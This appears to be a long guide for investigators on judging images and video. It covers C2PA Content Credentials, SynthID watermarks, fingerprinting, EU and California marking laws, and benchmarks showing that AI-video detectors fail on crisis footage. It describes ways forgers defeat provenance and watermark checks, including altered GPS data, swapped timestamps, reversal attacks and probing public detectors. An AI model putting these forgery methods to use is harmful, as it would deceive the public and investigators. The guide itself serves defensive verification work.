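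A related weakness affects location data, because Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS position in an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash does not cover. C2PA allows exclusion ranges so that photographers can later remove their location without breaking the signature. The researchers altered the position in a Pixel photograph, and Proofmode Verify, a validator on C2PA's approved list, accepted the file and displayed the false location. They suggest using additional signatures to handle such removals instead. Until that happens, an investigator should give a GPS position in an exclusion range no more weight than ordinary metadata, and check it against the streets in the picture.

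The last example involved no attacker. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot scheme for signing official media passed validation in January 2025. A year later the same file failed, though nobody had changed it. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. According to C2PA, a manifest without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. An investigator should therefore validate a file on the day it arrives, save the full report with the name and version of the validator, and add a trusted timestamp if the file lacks one.

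One of the researchers, Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, designed a rival standard called SEAL, according to Melcher System's *Securing the Visual Record*, so he has an interest in the outcome. That interest matters more for the team's advice on how far to rely on C2PA than for its demonstrations, which others can repeat with the same files and tools.

### C2PA's position and the newer versions

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study. Its fullest answer to critics is the paper from September 2025, which predates the study. In it, C2PA defends its use of certificates as a practice more than 30 years old and points out that a manifest can include both a trusted timestamp and evidence that the certificate was in good standing when the camera signed. The standard recommends that signers include the evidence of good standing but doesn't require it, partly because cameras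 are often offline. Much of the dispute is about this choice. Optional checks make the standard usable on more devices, but they also let a forger choose files and validators for which nobody makes the check.

IPTC told publishers in July 2026 that recent versions had dealt with the problems in early ones, "for example by requiring secure timestamps". That doesn't answer the objection, because requiring a timestamp in every file doesn't stop anyone from swapping that timestamp for another.

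Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. They had complained that validators disagree partly because a manifest might not show which version of the standard it follows. Version 2.3 lets the signing software declare this, but doesn't require it. Software can now record which trust list it used to check an ingredient. C2PA (2026) also lists support for live video, more detail about edits, and updates to how validators detect tampering. But the version history shows that 2.3 gave software more scope to leave parts of a file out of the hash, which is the opposite of what the researchers want. They say that the current version, 2.4, released in April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

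Who gets a certificate has also changed. C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025 to assess cameras, editing software, validators and certificate authorities. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. For products that create credentials, the certificate authority examines how well they protect their keys and the picture before it is signed, and writes a security level into the certificate.

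These levels help with a problem acknowledged by Microsoft, a founder of C2PA. Its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. The report calls for manufacturers to build in secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a chip that guard the key. Until they do, a validator can at least detect weaker protection from a lower security level, but validators still need a way to display it. A reader who sees only "trusted" can't tell a well-protected camera from a much weaker app, though an investigator can check the level in the certificate.

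C2PA says that being on its list of approved products is an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues dispute this because they found that certification relied largely on companies' reports about themselves, that nobody examined the source code, and that the programme set no security requirements for validators. They reviewed an early version of the programme, so parts of this may have improved. The lack of security requirements for validators is the most worrying problem, since in the Nikon case the company revoked the certificate but validators failed to report the revocation.

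Young and colleagues also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. Credentials can mislead in this way even without an attacker. If the picture editor uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the sky above the apartment block, her software correctly records an AI edit, and a platform that reads the manifest may then label a photograph of real damage "AI". Young and colleagues recommend that validators show where in the picture each edit was made, with a thumbnail of the earlier version if possible, so that viewers can see that only the dust was removed.

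### Where credentials exist and where they get lost

In October 2023, Leica released the M11-P, the first consumer camera with the standard built in. Nikon has since added it to high-end cameras, and Canon offers it to news organisations on two models. Sony supports it on still cameras and on a professional video camera, the PXW-Z300. Google's Pixel 10 phone supports it, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials only to images edited with AI. Most phones that eyewitnesses carry still don't sign the photos and videos they take.

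A few broadcasters have gone further. France Télévisions signs its daily news programmes, and at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026 Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism. Signed images were still rare on news sites, although *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* calls 2025 a turning point. That report comes from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard. IPTC's July crawl found 15 signed images, 0.22% of the sample, and four of them came from IPTC's own website. The share had more than doubled by November, though with a larger set of publishers.

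Many files lose their credentials before they reach the reader. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" icon on pictures with valid credentials but removes the manifest from the copy it shows, so a user who downloads the picture can't check it. A blogger, Goedecke, reports that sending a picture through Facebook's messages also strips its manifest. He suggests cost as one reason, because manifests add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. TikTok reads manifests on upload and labels AI-generated files, and YouTube uses manifests to mark video that came from a camera.

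Newsrooms lose manifests too. Schellmann and colleagues describe an unnamed news organisation that set out to keep its manifests intact from the camera to the reader. The program that imported photographs into its system stripped the manifests, and the newsroom had to persuade the vendor to fix this. When its archive supplier later moved to a cloud service, staff mistakenly thought for a while that the manifests had vanished again. The scare showed how much the newsroom depended on other companies' product decisions. Its manifests now survive in its internal systems, but its publishing software doesn't support the standard, so it removes them before the pictures reach the public.

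That newsroom can still use credentials to check a freelancer's file or answer a court's questions about a photograph, but its readers have to take its word. Schellmann and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a famous national newspaper might even weaken its own brand by displaying a second badge, while a local paper that carries foreign news might gain trust. They are more critical of social media companies, which verification experts have long asked to keep metadata attached to uploads. Companies on C2PA's own steering committee have chosen not to.

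### Risks to photographers and sources

A record of where a file came from can also lead the police to the person who made it. A manifest may contain the time, the place and details of the camera, any of which could endanger a source who has filmed a massacre. Schellmann and colleagues report that some news organisations deliberately send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't support the standard. Their pictures then appear without credentials beside signed pictures from safer assignments, and may look less reliable as a result.

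Removing the name and location may not be enough. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the security study with work on surveillance by Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS, who had warned that certificates could link a person's pictures to one another. Golaszewski and colleagues tested this and found that even a device that uses a new certificate for every photograph leaves other consistent details, such as software versions and sequences of edits, which can be enough to tie the pictures to the same device.

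Checking a file also creates a risk. A website that validates uploads receives the whole picture, its metadata, and the user's IP address. Some tools validate files on the user's own computer but still contact a server once a minute, which reveals when an investigator is working and for how long. A sensitive file is safer to check on an offline computer, which the NSA guidance says is possible if the user copies the necessary certificates across beforehand. McCollum also sees a benefit if credentials stop validating within a year, because nobody can then use them to build a reliable profile of a photographer over a long career.

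The standard lets people remove sensitive statements and makes the use of credentials optional. But the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that a company's implementation could override these protections. IPTC says few tools yet support removing individual statements well. It recommends that publishers strip every manifest from a photograph before publication and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects the photographer, but readers can no longer trace the history back to the camera and have to trust the publisher instead. If a dispute is likely, the newsroom should keep the original file and its first manifest somewhere safe, since it may have to show them to a judge in private.

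### Whether to rely on them when much is at stake

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. An NSA employee helped write their study, but the NSA's own guidance of January 2025 urges organisations to start early and suggests credentials for crime scene photography and evidence collection. *Public content provenance for organizations*, written by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security with its British counterpart, also encourages organisations to build a verifiable record of what they publish.

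The guidance is older than the study and is based on a different kind of work. C2PA counts the NSA document among its independent reviews, and IPTC cites it in answer to whether the credentials can be hacked. But the document says that the details of secure implementation are outside its scope. It did not involve any attempt to break the system, so its support is weak evidence that the system is hard to break.

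Much of the agencies' and researchers' advice is still compatible. The agencies mainly tell organisations to attach credentials and stop destroying metadata, which is little burden to an honest photographer unless she needs to hide. The researchers mainly warn people who receive files not to treat a good result as proof. A police force could reasonably sign its crime scene photographs and still call the officer who took them. The advice conflicts when a signed file comes from a stranger and no witness is available, because a forger with a misused key would present the same kind of file. For such cases, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) sensibly suggests checking the signed history against other evidence in the file and investigating any conflict.

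An investigator who gets a "trusted" result for the photograph of the apartment block should run a second validator, ask the camera maker whether it has revoked the certificate, and ask the newspaper for the unedited file. The newspaper can then put the investigator in touch with the photographer, who can say which street she was standing in.

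## Checking for watermarks and fingerprints

Reposting a video usually strips its Content Credentials, but a watermark can survive because it is part of the picture or sound. Investigators should look for one even when a validator finds no manifest. The most widespread watermark is SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023. Google said in 2026 that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to SecurityBrief UK. Other companies have adopted it too, including OpenAI, whose *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for its images in May and for its audio in July.

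### How SynthID works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermarking system for still images with two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After a generator makes a picture, the encoder changes the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that depends on the picture. The decoder can score any image without comparing it to the original, and the score is high if the pattern is there.

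Engineers train the encoder and decoder together. They crop, compress or otherwise edit marked and unmarked images, penalise the decoder for each wrong answer, and limit how visibly a marked image may differ from the original. A stronger pattern would survive more editing but be easier to see. The encoder can also write a short message, called the payload, into the pattern. This message can distinguish one company's output from another's. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

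Someone still has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing the image's score with those of images known to be unmarked. Suppose that 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the disputed one. Adding one to each number gives 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the limit is 0.001, the system reports a watermark. It can also run a similar comparison with marked images, and decline to answer when the score is ambiguous.

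A false-positive limit of 0.001 means that a detector will wrongly flag about one unmarked image in a thousand, or about a thousand if a platform scans a million genuine photographs. A detection from a mass scan is therefore weaker evidence than one in a file that somebody already had reason to doubt.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. With false alarms held at 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of the watermarked images, while the best competing system detected about 91%. It detected 98% when several edits were combined at their most severe settings. The developer ran these tests itself, and they covered ordinary editing rather than deliberate removal. The team considers perfect security impossible and aims to make attacks difficult and expensive. In the Microsoft study, Young and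 colleagues cite researchers who removed other invisible watermarks almost completely with little visible damage.

### What a result supports

Anyone can now use Google's SynthID Detector. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, it covers images, video and audio made with AI from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and will soon cover Apple's. A detection is strong evidence that one of these companies' tools created or edited the file. It doesn't identify the person who used the tool or show how much of the picture is synthetic, though Google's *SynthID Detector* says the detector can highlight the parts most likely to carry the watermark.

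An investigator who needs a repeatable result is better served by this detector than by a chatbot. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning", so its answer combines the watermark check with the model's inference.

A missing watermark reveals little about a file's origin. Genuine camera footage usually has none, and neither does the output of many open models, which people can download and run themselves. Other generators use watermarks that SynthID's decoder can't read. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the image generators surveyed. When OpenAI's checking tool for its own products finds no signal, it reports no conclusion about the file's origin.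 SynthID survives most everyday edits, so its absence is some evidence that a current Google model didn't make an image, unless somebody has tried to remove the mark.

### The supposed march for Palestine

In September 2026, a Facebook video appeared to show a huge crowd marching for Palestine in the UK. Full Fact's *Video of huge pro-Palestine rally in the UK is AI-generated* (2026) reported Google's SynthID watermark in both the picture and the sound, along with other signs of AI, and judged the video fake.

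Full Fact found the mark in both the picture and the sound. If only one had carried it, the other might have been real, as when someone lays AI-made chanting over footage of a real march. Finding it in both also makes a false alarm less likely, because the software would have had to be wrong about each separately.

Even when a video has two watermarks, someone may have altered a real recording with Google's tools. Full Fact acknowledged this about another supposed protest, in a column reposted as Newswav's *Fact check*, and relied on further clues, such as buses travelling backwards, to conclude that AI had made the whole clip. The other signs of AI in the Palestine video matter for the same reason. The name SynthID also no longer identifies the company behind a watermark. Full Fact's later check of a fake march, *Video of ‘British Muslims’ marching for ‘halal standards’ is an AI fake*, specified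 that the watermark was Google's and not OpenAI's.

The result applies only to this video. Finding out how many people have really marched for Palestine in Britain takes other evidence.

### Matching fingerprints

Fingerprinting leaves the file unchanged. Software computes a short code from how a picture looks and searches for similar codes in a database. One simple method shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this code changes little or not at all when somebody recompresses the file. Newer methods use neural networks to compute the code. Platforms have long used fingerprints to find copies of known child abuse images and copyrighted videos.

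The meaning of a fingerprint match depends on the database. A match in an AI company's database of its models' output suggests that one of those models made the disputed picture. A match in a news archive might show that a picture of last night's explosion is several years old. Investigators can't normally search an AI company's database, so they mostly rely on reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online.

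False matches become more common as a database grows. If two unrelated pictures have a one in 100 million chance of matching, a photograph checked against a database of a billion unrelated pictures would produce about ten false matches on average. Gowal and colleagues say that companies therefore need rules on how long to keep fingerprints, so the fingerprints of older output may no longer be available to match.

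A correct match can mislead too, because a small edit may change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint. If someone painted a gun into a protester's hand, the altered picture might still match the original, so a person has to compare the two.

### What Microsoft counts as high confidence

Young and colleagues asked which combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint justify a confident answer. They imagined a company that generates an image on its own servers, signs it, and adds a watermark containing an ID number. The company also keeps a copy of the manifest, which a checker can find through the ID number or the image's fingerprint. The researchers listed 60 combinations of results a checker might get, allowing for attacks and errors, and rated 20 of them high-confidence.

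High confidence here means that the file is exactly the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the statements in its manifest. The statements could still be false, although Microsoft says it could vouch for them if it had generated and signed the image on its own servers.

In 16 of the 20 combinations, the file still has a valid manifest whose hash matches, so the other checks don't matter. In the other four, the manifest is missing or fails, but the watermark leads to the stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file. The study pairs signed provenance with a watermark because the manifest, which can hold a detailed history and prove an exact match, is easier to lose than the watermark. The watermark holds little information, though, and a detector can be wrong or a forger can copy the mark.

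The pairing can restore the credentials of a file that has lost only its metadata, but social media platforms usually recompress pictures as well, and then the hash no longer matches. Young and colleagues rate a result without a matching hash as low-confidence. They recommend giving forensic investigators access to such results but generally withholding them from the public, who might trust them too much. An investigator could use the ID number to ask the company for its original and compare the two images.

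Different pictures can share a fingerprint, sometimes because an attacker arranged it, so a person has to review each match. The study therefore excludes fingerprints from the high-confidence class. This seems too strict when a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file exactly. The file should then be the one that was signed, however the checker found the manifest, but Young and colleagues still give this combination their lowest rating and ask for human review.

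Offline cameras fall short for a different reason, which is that the owner controls the device and may be the forger. A company, by contrast, has an interest in keeping its signing servers trustworthy. The owner of a laptop can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Even if the hardware stops her from copying the signing key, it may still let another program use the key, so a valid signature would not show that a camera took the picture. Phones are easier to secure, because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has overridden their protections and can confirm that the signing app is unmodified.

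As a result, high-confidence authentication is easiest to get for synthetic pictures from large companies and hardest for a bystander's video of a shooting. Young and colleagues recognise this problem and want secure capture to become widely available, including in places with poor internet access.

### Reversal attacks

Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial edit, such as removing a speck of dust, so that platforms label the picture "AI". A watermark check alone is especially vulnerable because it gives no history of what changed. Conversely, a forger can replace a synthetic picture's provenance data to make it look as if it came from a camera. Young and colleagues also describe a way to cast doubt on a genuine file without changing it. Someone makes an AI imitation of the file, has a detector correctly identify the imitation as synthetic,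 and uses that result to dispute the original.

Showing where an edit was made and checking for revoked certificates help against the first two attacks. To guard against the imitation trick, an investigator can check that the file the detector tested has the same hash as the disputed recording, or compare the two closely if only a recompressed copy is available.

Someone might also copy an AI company's watermark onto a genuine photograph. SynthID makes this harder by tying the pattern to the picture. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company could also accept the watermark only if the image's fingerprint matches its stored output, and the photograph would normally fail that test.

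An attacker with unlimited access to a public detector can learn from its results how to defeat the watermark. Young and colleagues want safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before companies open their detectors to the public. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries. Keeping detectors private would reduce this risk, but a small newsroom or a defendant would then have to rely on someone else to run the check.

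### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Nemecek and colleagues studied files in which a valid manifest presents a picture as human work but a watermark marks it as AI-made. This can happen because C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, and software checks the manifest and the watermark separately.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model, and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They signed one set of copies with a manifest that disclosed the AI origin and another with a manifest that mentioned only human editing. A public Content Credentials validator displayed an image from the second set as human-edited. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' homemade certificate.

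They then tested a joint check, which flags any file whose valid manifest doesn't mention AI but whose pixels contain an AI watermark. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The check counted a watermark as detected if the decoder recovered at least 75% of its 256 bits. Unmarked images scored about 50% on average, as random guessing would, and no marked image scored below 90%.

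The perfect score shows that the check works when a robust watermark survives and the checker can read it. But all the pictures were AI-made, so the experiment doesn't show how often the check would flag genuine photographs. The paper calls the contradictory files "authenticated fakes", which would be too harsh for some files outside the experiment. A photographer might remove dust with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then export the picture from a program that has no record of the earlier edit. An investigator who finds a contradiction should ask for the original file and the editing history.

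Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing software to check for a watermark before issuing a manifest. OpenAI's tool now reports both the watermark and the manifest for a file, so they are easier to compare, but it covers only OpenAI's own marks.

### Laws that require marks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as synthetic in a machine-readable form. Deployers, those who use the systems, must label deepfakes and certain texts. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

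Independent experts drew up the accompanying code of practice, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and the Commission published it on 10 June. Companies that sign it agree to combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. In October OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the Act.

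California's AI Transparency Act takes effect in stages, which Young and colleagues set out in January 2026:

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and keep standard provenance data, and let users inspect it |
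| January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users the option of adding provenance data to recordings |

On this timetable, only the providers' duties are in force at the end of 2026. The platform duties could help investigators most, because most credentials disappear on platforms. But Young and colleagues warn that the law's reference to "widely adopted specifications" may lead platforms to display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, as if it were as reliable as a signed manifest. The law also requires marks that are permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, but novices can already remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones.

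Both laws work mainly through companies that regulators can identify and fine. The laws will do little about a forger who runs an unmarked open model on a home computer, or a foreign developer who ignores them. California's rule for hosting sites may make unmarked models harder to find from January, but it won't affect copies people have already downloaded. The EU's duty to label deepfakes doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, because Article 3 of the Act excludes them from its definition of a deployer. Neither law's marking duties help with a genuine video under a false caption, because the video contains nothing synthetic to mark.

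## Running forensic detectors and judging their results

Some open models add no signature or watermark to the fakes they produce, so an investigator who suspects one has to examine the picture itself. Forensic detectors search it for traces that cameras, editing programs and AI generators leave. They can run on almost any file but have done badly in recent tests on footage of wars and disasters.

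### What detectors look for

Some traces come from the camera, because the pixels on a sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light. Each camera therefore adds its own faint noise pattern to every picture. An examiner can average the noise from several dozen photographs taken with one phone, then test whether a disputed picture contains the same pattern. If the pattern is missing from one area, someone may have pasted or painted something there. The examiner needs the phone, or at least other pictures from it. Jan Lukáš and two colleagues published this method in 2006, and *Seeing What Matters* (2025), a paper on detecting AI video, still cites it.

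Compression also leaves traces. JPEG software divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off the numbers that describe the detail in each. Editing the picture and saving it again rounds the numbers a second time, which can leave a recognisable pattern. An area pasted from another file may have a different compression history from its surroundings. But every repost compresses the file again, so signs of repeated saving are normal in a clip from social media.

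Lighting and geometry in a real photograph obey physical rules. In a photograph of a sunlit street, straight lines drawn from points on the shadows through the matching points on the objects should all meet at one point. If one person's shadow doesn't fit, someone may have added that person. Hany Farid, a Berkeley researcher who helped found digital forensics, checks shadows and reflections for such inconsistencies. A forged photograph of John Kerry beside Jane Fonda, from the 2004 US election campaign, helped lead him to physics (Longreads, 2026, summarising a profile in Science). This kind of analysis can work even on heavily compressed images, but it takes time, and grainy footage of an explosion at night may have no usable shadows.

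Video detectors can also look at motion. D3, for example, measures how the picture changes from frame to frame and how the pace of that change varies. Other detectors look for marks left by the generator. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reality Perception Gap* that generators leave low-level artifacts when they enlarge a picture and remove noise from it. WaveRep, introduced in *Seeing What Matters*, detects such artifacts in the fine detail, where a viewer would not notice them.

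### Classifiers and multimodal models

Most detectors are classifiers trained on many labelled examples of real and synthetic media. Training adjusts the software until its scores separate the two. The developer doesn't have to specify which traces matter, but the software may learn a difference that has nothing to do with AI. For example, many collections of test images store the real ones as JPEGs and the fakes as PNGs. When Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) converted the fakes to lightly compressed JPEGs in *Video as Natural Augmentation*, the accuracy of a detector called SAFE fell from 94.8% to 50.2%, apparently because it had learned to tell file formats apart.

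A general multimodal model, such as Gemini or GPT, accepts images as well as text, so anyone can upload a clip and ask whether AI made it. The model has had no special training for this task. It explains its answer fluently, but that doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Developers have also trained such models further on videos labelled as real or synthetic, producing detectors such as Skyra and BusterX++.

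### How to read the scores

Suppose an examiner tests a detector on five real clips and four fakes. The detector scores each clip from 0 to 100, with higher scores for clips that look more synthetic. The real clips get 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70, and the fakes get 25, 60, 80 and 95. The examiner treats anything above 50 as fake.

Recall on fakes is the share of fakes that the detector catches, here three of the four, or 75%. The detector also accepts four of the five real clips, or 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two figures, 77.5%. A detector that called everything fake would have 100% recall on fakes but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

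AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real clip, so it doesn't depend on where the examiner sets the threshold. In the example, the fake scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 85%. Guessing gives about 50%. A detector with an AUC below 50% tends to score real clips higher than fakes.

A detector with a good AUC can still make too many false accusations. The false-positive rate, the share of real clips that the detector wrongly flags, is one in five here. To avoid flagging the real clip that scored 70, the examiner would have to raise the threshold to 70, and the detector would then catch only two of the four fakes. Since a wrong result could discredit an honest eyewitness, Liu and colleagues recommend that tests also report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 1%.

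Judging a detector requires both the share of fakes it misses and the share of real images it wrongly flags. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test on credible-looking AI images, an open-source detector called AI-vs-Real caught 78.7% of the fakes, and a commercial service, Hive AI, caught 75.2%. But AI-vs-Real also flagged 69.1% of the real images as fake, while Hive AI flagged only 0.9%.

### RA-Bench

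*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) introduced RA-Bench, a test built from real footage of wars, disasters, accidents and similar events. The researchers collected 675 public videos, cut them into scenes, and kept 1,830 clips averaging about ten seconds. They used Gemini to describe each clip, then gave the description and the clip's first frame to nine AI video generators. Four were open models and five were closed commercial ones, including Kling, Runway and Seedance 2.0. This produced 16,056 fakes. A forger could use the same method to add an explosion to a news photograph of a real street.

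The researchers saved all the clips with the same type of compression and removed the sound, so that detectors couldn't use differences in compression or sound to tell real clips from fake ones.

The first seven detectors tested on RA-Bench were traditional ones, mostly trained classifiers, with published AUCs from 67.6% to 98.6%. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% on Runway's clips to 57.3% on clips from LTX, an open model. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with 5% for flagging clips at random. Choosing a detector by its earlier results wouldn't have helped much. UnivFD had ranked second of six detectors on an earlier test and came last of the same six on RA-Bench.

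Ten general multimodal models also did poorly. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when asked for a simple verdict, but only 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0. GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99% of the real clips and caught fewer than 5% of the fakes. The wording of the question could greatly affect the results. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-0.8B, caught 19.7% of the fakes when asked for a simple verdict and 97.8% when asked for a structured diagnosis of the same clips. Asking for more detail didn't necessarily produce more evidence, since Gemini gave the same score to all five aspects of a video in 55.2% of its complete answers. These models were available in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

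Two versions of Skyra, a tuned model, had the best balanced accuracy, at 68.5% and 69.5%. BusterX++ detected only 4.1% to 9.1% of the fakes, depending on the generator, because it classified nearly everything as real.

Twenty human reviewers then watched the clips in random order and labelled each one real, generated or uncertain. They recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open generators, but only 52.9% of those from closed ones and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also labelled real clips as generated 22.8% of the time.

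Five reviewers in a row had called 633 of the fakes real. Gemini's balanced accuracy on these fakes was about 54%, and the seven traditional detectors had an average AUC of 47.5%, so software did not make up for what people missed.

The last experiment simulated sharing on social media, using 150 of the real clips and their fake counterparts. Before sharing, the tuned models caught 46.0% of the fakes on average, counting each version and prompt format separately. Recompressing the clips reduced this to 29.9%. When the researchers also halved the width and height, lowered the frame rate and added a fake news badge, the models caught 1.4%. Adding only the badge to the recompressed clips cut the rate from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the badge was not evidence of whether the scene was real.

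After all this, the models labeled almost every clip real, including nearly all of the fakes, so a "real" result from one of them on a reposted clip is almost no evidence that the clip is authentic.

### Why the detectors failed

Skyra's failure is the easiest to explain, because the model had probably learned to use clip length as a clue. Its standard prompt contains 16 frames from a clip, each labelled with its time. Liang and colleagues noticed that one version of Skyra caught 33.8% of a generator's fakes when their lengths varied, but 96.4% when the same generator made them all about five seconds long. When they replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, balanced accuracy fell to about 54% for one version and 55% for the other. In the data published with Skyra, clips that ended at exactly five seconds were more likely to have one label than the other.

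*Skyra* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for BusterX++'s errors. In one clip it describes, BusterX++ judged the overall look of the scene and missed a local violation of physics that people readily notice. The paper was promoting its own competing detector, but its explanation fits the effect of the news badge, which changed the look of a clip without changing the event.

The tuned models also had more trouble catching fakes that started from a genuine frame. They caught 70.5% of one generator's fakes when it worked from text alone, 42.7% when it was also given a real first frame, and 28.3% when it was given a real first and last frame. The traditional detectors didn't follow this pattern, so no single kind of fake was hardest for every tool.

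The study can't show exactly how much worse detectors have become, because the published AUCs were measured on different videos. All its main fakes began with a real frame, and none had sound. It didn't test commercial detection services such as Hive AI, and its reviewers couldn't see who had posted a clip or what else that account had posted. A newsroom with a better tool and the original file might get much more accurate results.

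A later test by another team supported some of these findings. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos that they had put through simulated reposting on platforms such as WhatsApp and TikTok. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes. Its AUC was 93% on clean copies of the videos but fell to nearly 50% after five reposts, because compression had removed the fine detail it relies on. D3's AUC stayed at about 69% however often the videos were recompressed, but it caught hardly any fakes at a 1% false-positive rate.

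Ordinary camera faults caused false alarms. These faults included autofocus that kept hunting and the way some sensors skew fast-moving objects. D3's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with such faults than on other real videos. Someone who films a missile strike on a phone while running is likely to produce footage with these faults.

### Studies with better results

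Results are more encouraging on AIGVDBench, a benchmark that *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced in January. It contains more than 440,000 videos and the output of 31 generators. The researchers tested 33 detectors, training most of them on clips from one generator to see whether they could recognise videos from others. A detector called Effort had an average AUC of 94% on 11 closed generators. Most of the general multimodal models had an accuracy near 50%.

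The contrast with RA-Bench probably comes largely from how the videos were chosen. AIGVDBench took its real clips from one collection of high-definition video and its closed-generator fakes from sources such as company demonstrations and users' posts. These fakes may therefore differ from the real clips in subject and style as well as origin, which would make them easier to detect. RA-Bench pairs every fake with a real clip that opens on the same frame. The detector ForgeLens had an AUC of 92.9% on LTX's image-based clips in AIGVDBench and 64.1% on the LTX clips in RA-Bench. AIGVDBench also leaves out Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, and most of its closed generators date from 2023 or 2024.

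VINA, the detector Li and colleagues released in May 2026, performs better on media found online. Image detectors often fail on video, and *Beyond Deepfake Images* (2024) ruled out compression as the cause and attributed the failure mainly to video generators leaving different traces from image generators. Li and colleagues blame both the generators and the way people make and share video. Motion blur and compression remove fine detail, and many videos use a narrower range of brightness than still images. The researchers trained VINA on still images and video frames together so that it would learn to ignore these differences.

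VINA's accuracy averaged 90.4% on four sets of videos. On sets of still images found "in the wild", many of them from social media, it averaged 92.9%, with 82.7% on the hardest set. The 92.9% doesn't show how well VINA handles reposted video, because those sets contain only still images. VINA examines only the middle frame of a video, so it can't detect an object moving impossibly. The published results also give overall accuracy rather than recall at a low false-positive rate.

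Neither RA-Bench nor Liu and colleagues' test includes VINA. They did test an earlier detector by the same lead researcher, and it caught 3.2% of the fakes at a 1% false-positive rate. That detector had averaged 85.0% on VINA's four video sets. VINA may be an improvement, but a newsroom should try it on reposted crisis footage before depending on it.

### Explosions, floods and bridges

In June 2025, a grainy black-and-white clip appeared to show a bomb hitting the entrance of Evin prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but CBS News reported that the sign above the door was wrong and that the explosion looked inconsistent. Farid thought someone had probably made the video from a still image. WITNESS, whose rapid response service connects journalists with forensic experts, had several teams examine the clip. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen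 and Wojciak, 2026) reports that the teams repeatedly found that many of the most advanced detectors needed a person in the picture.

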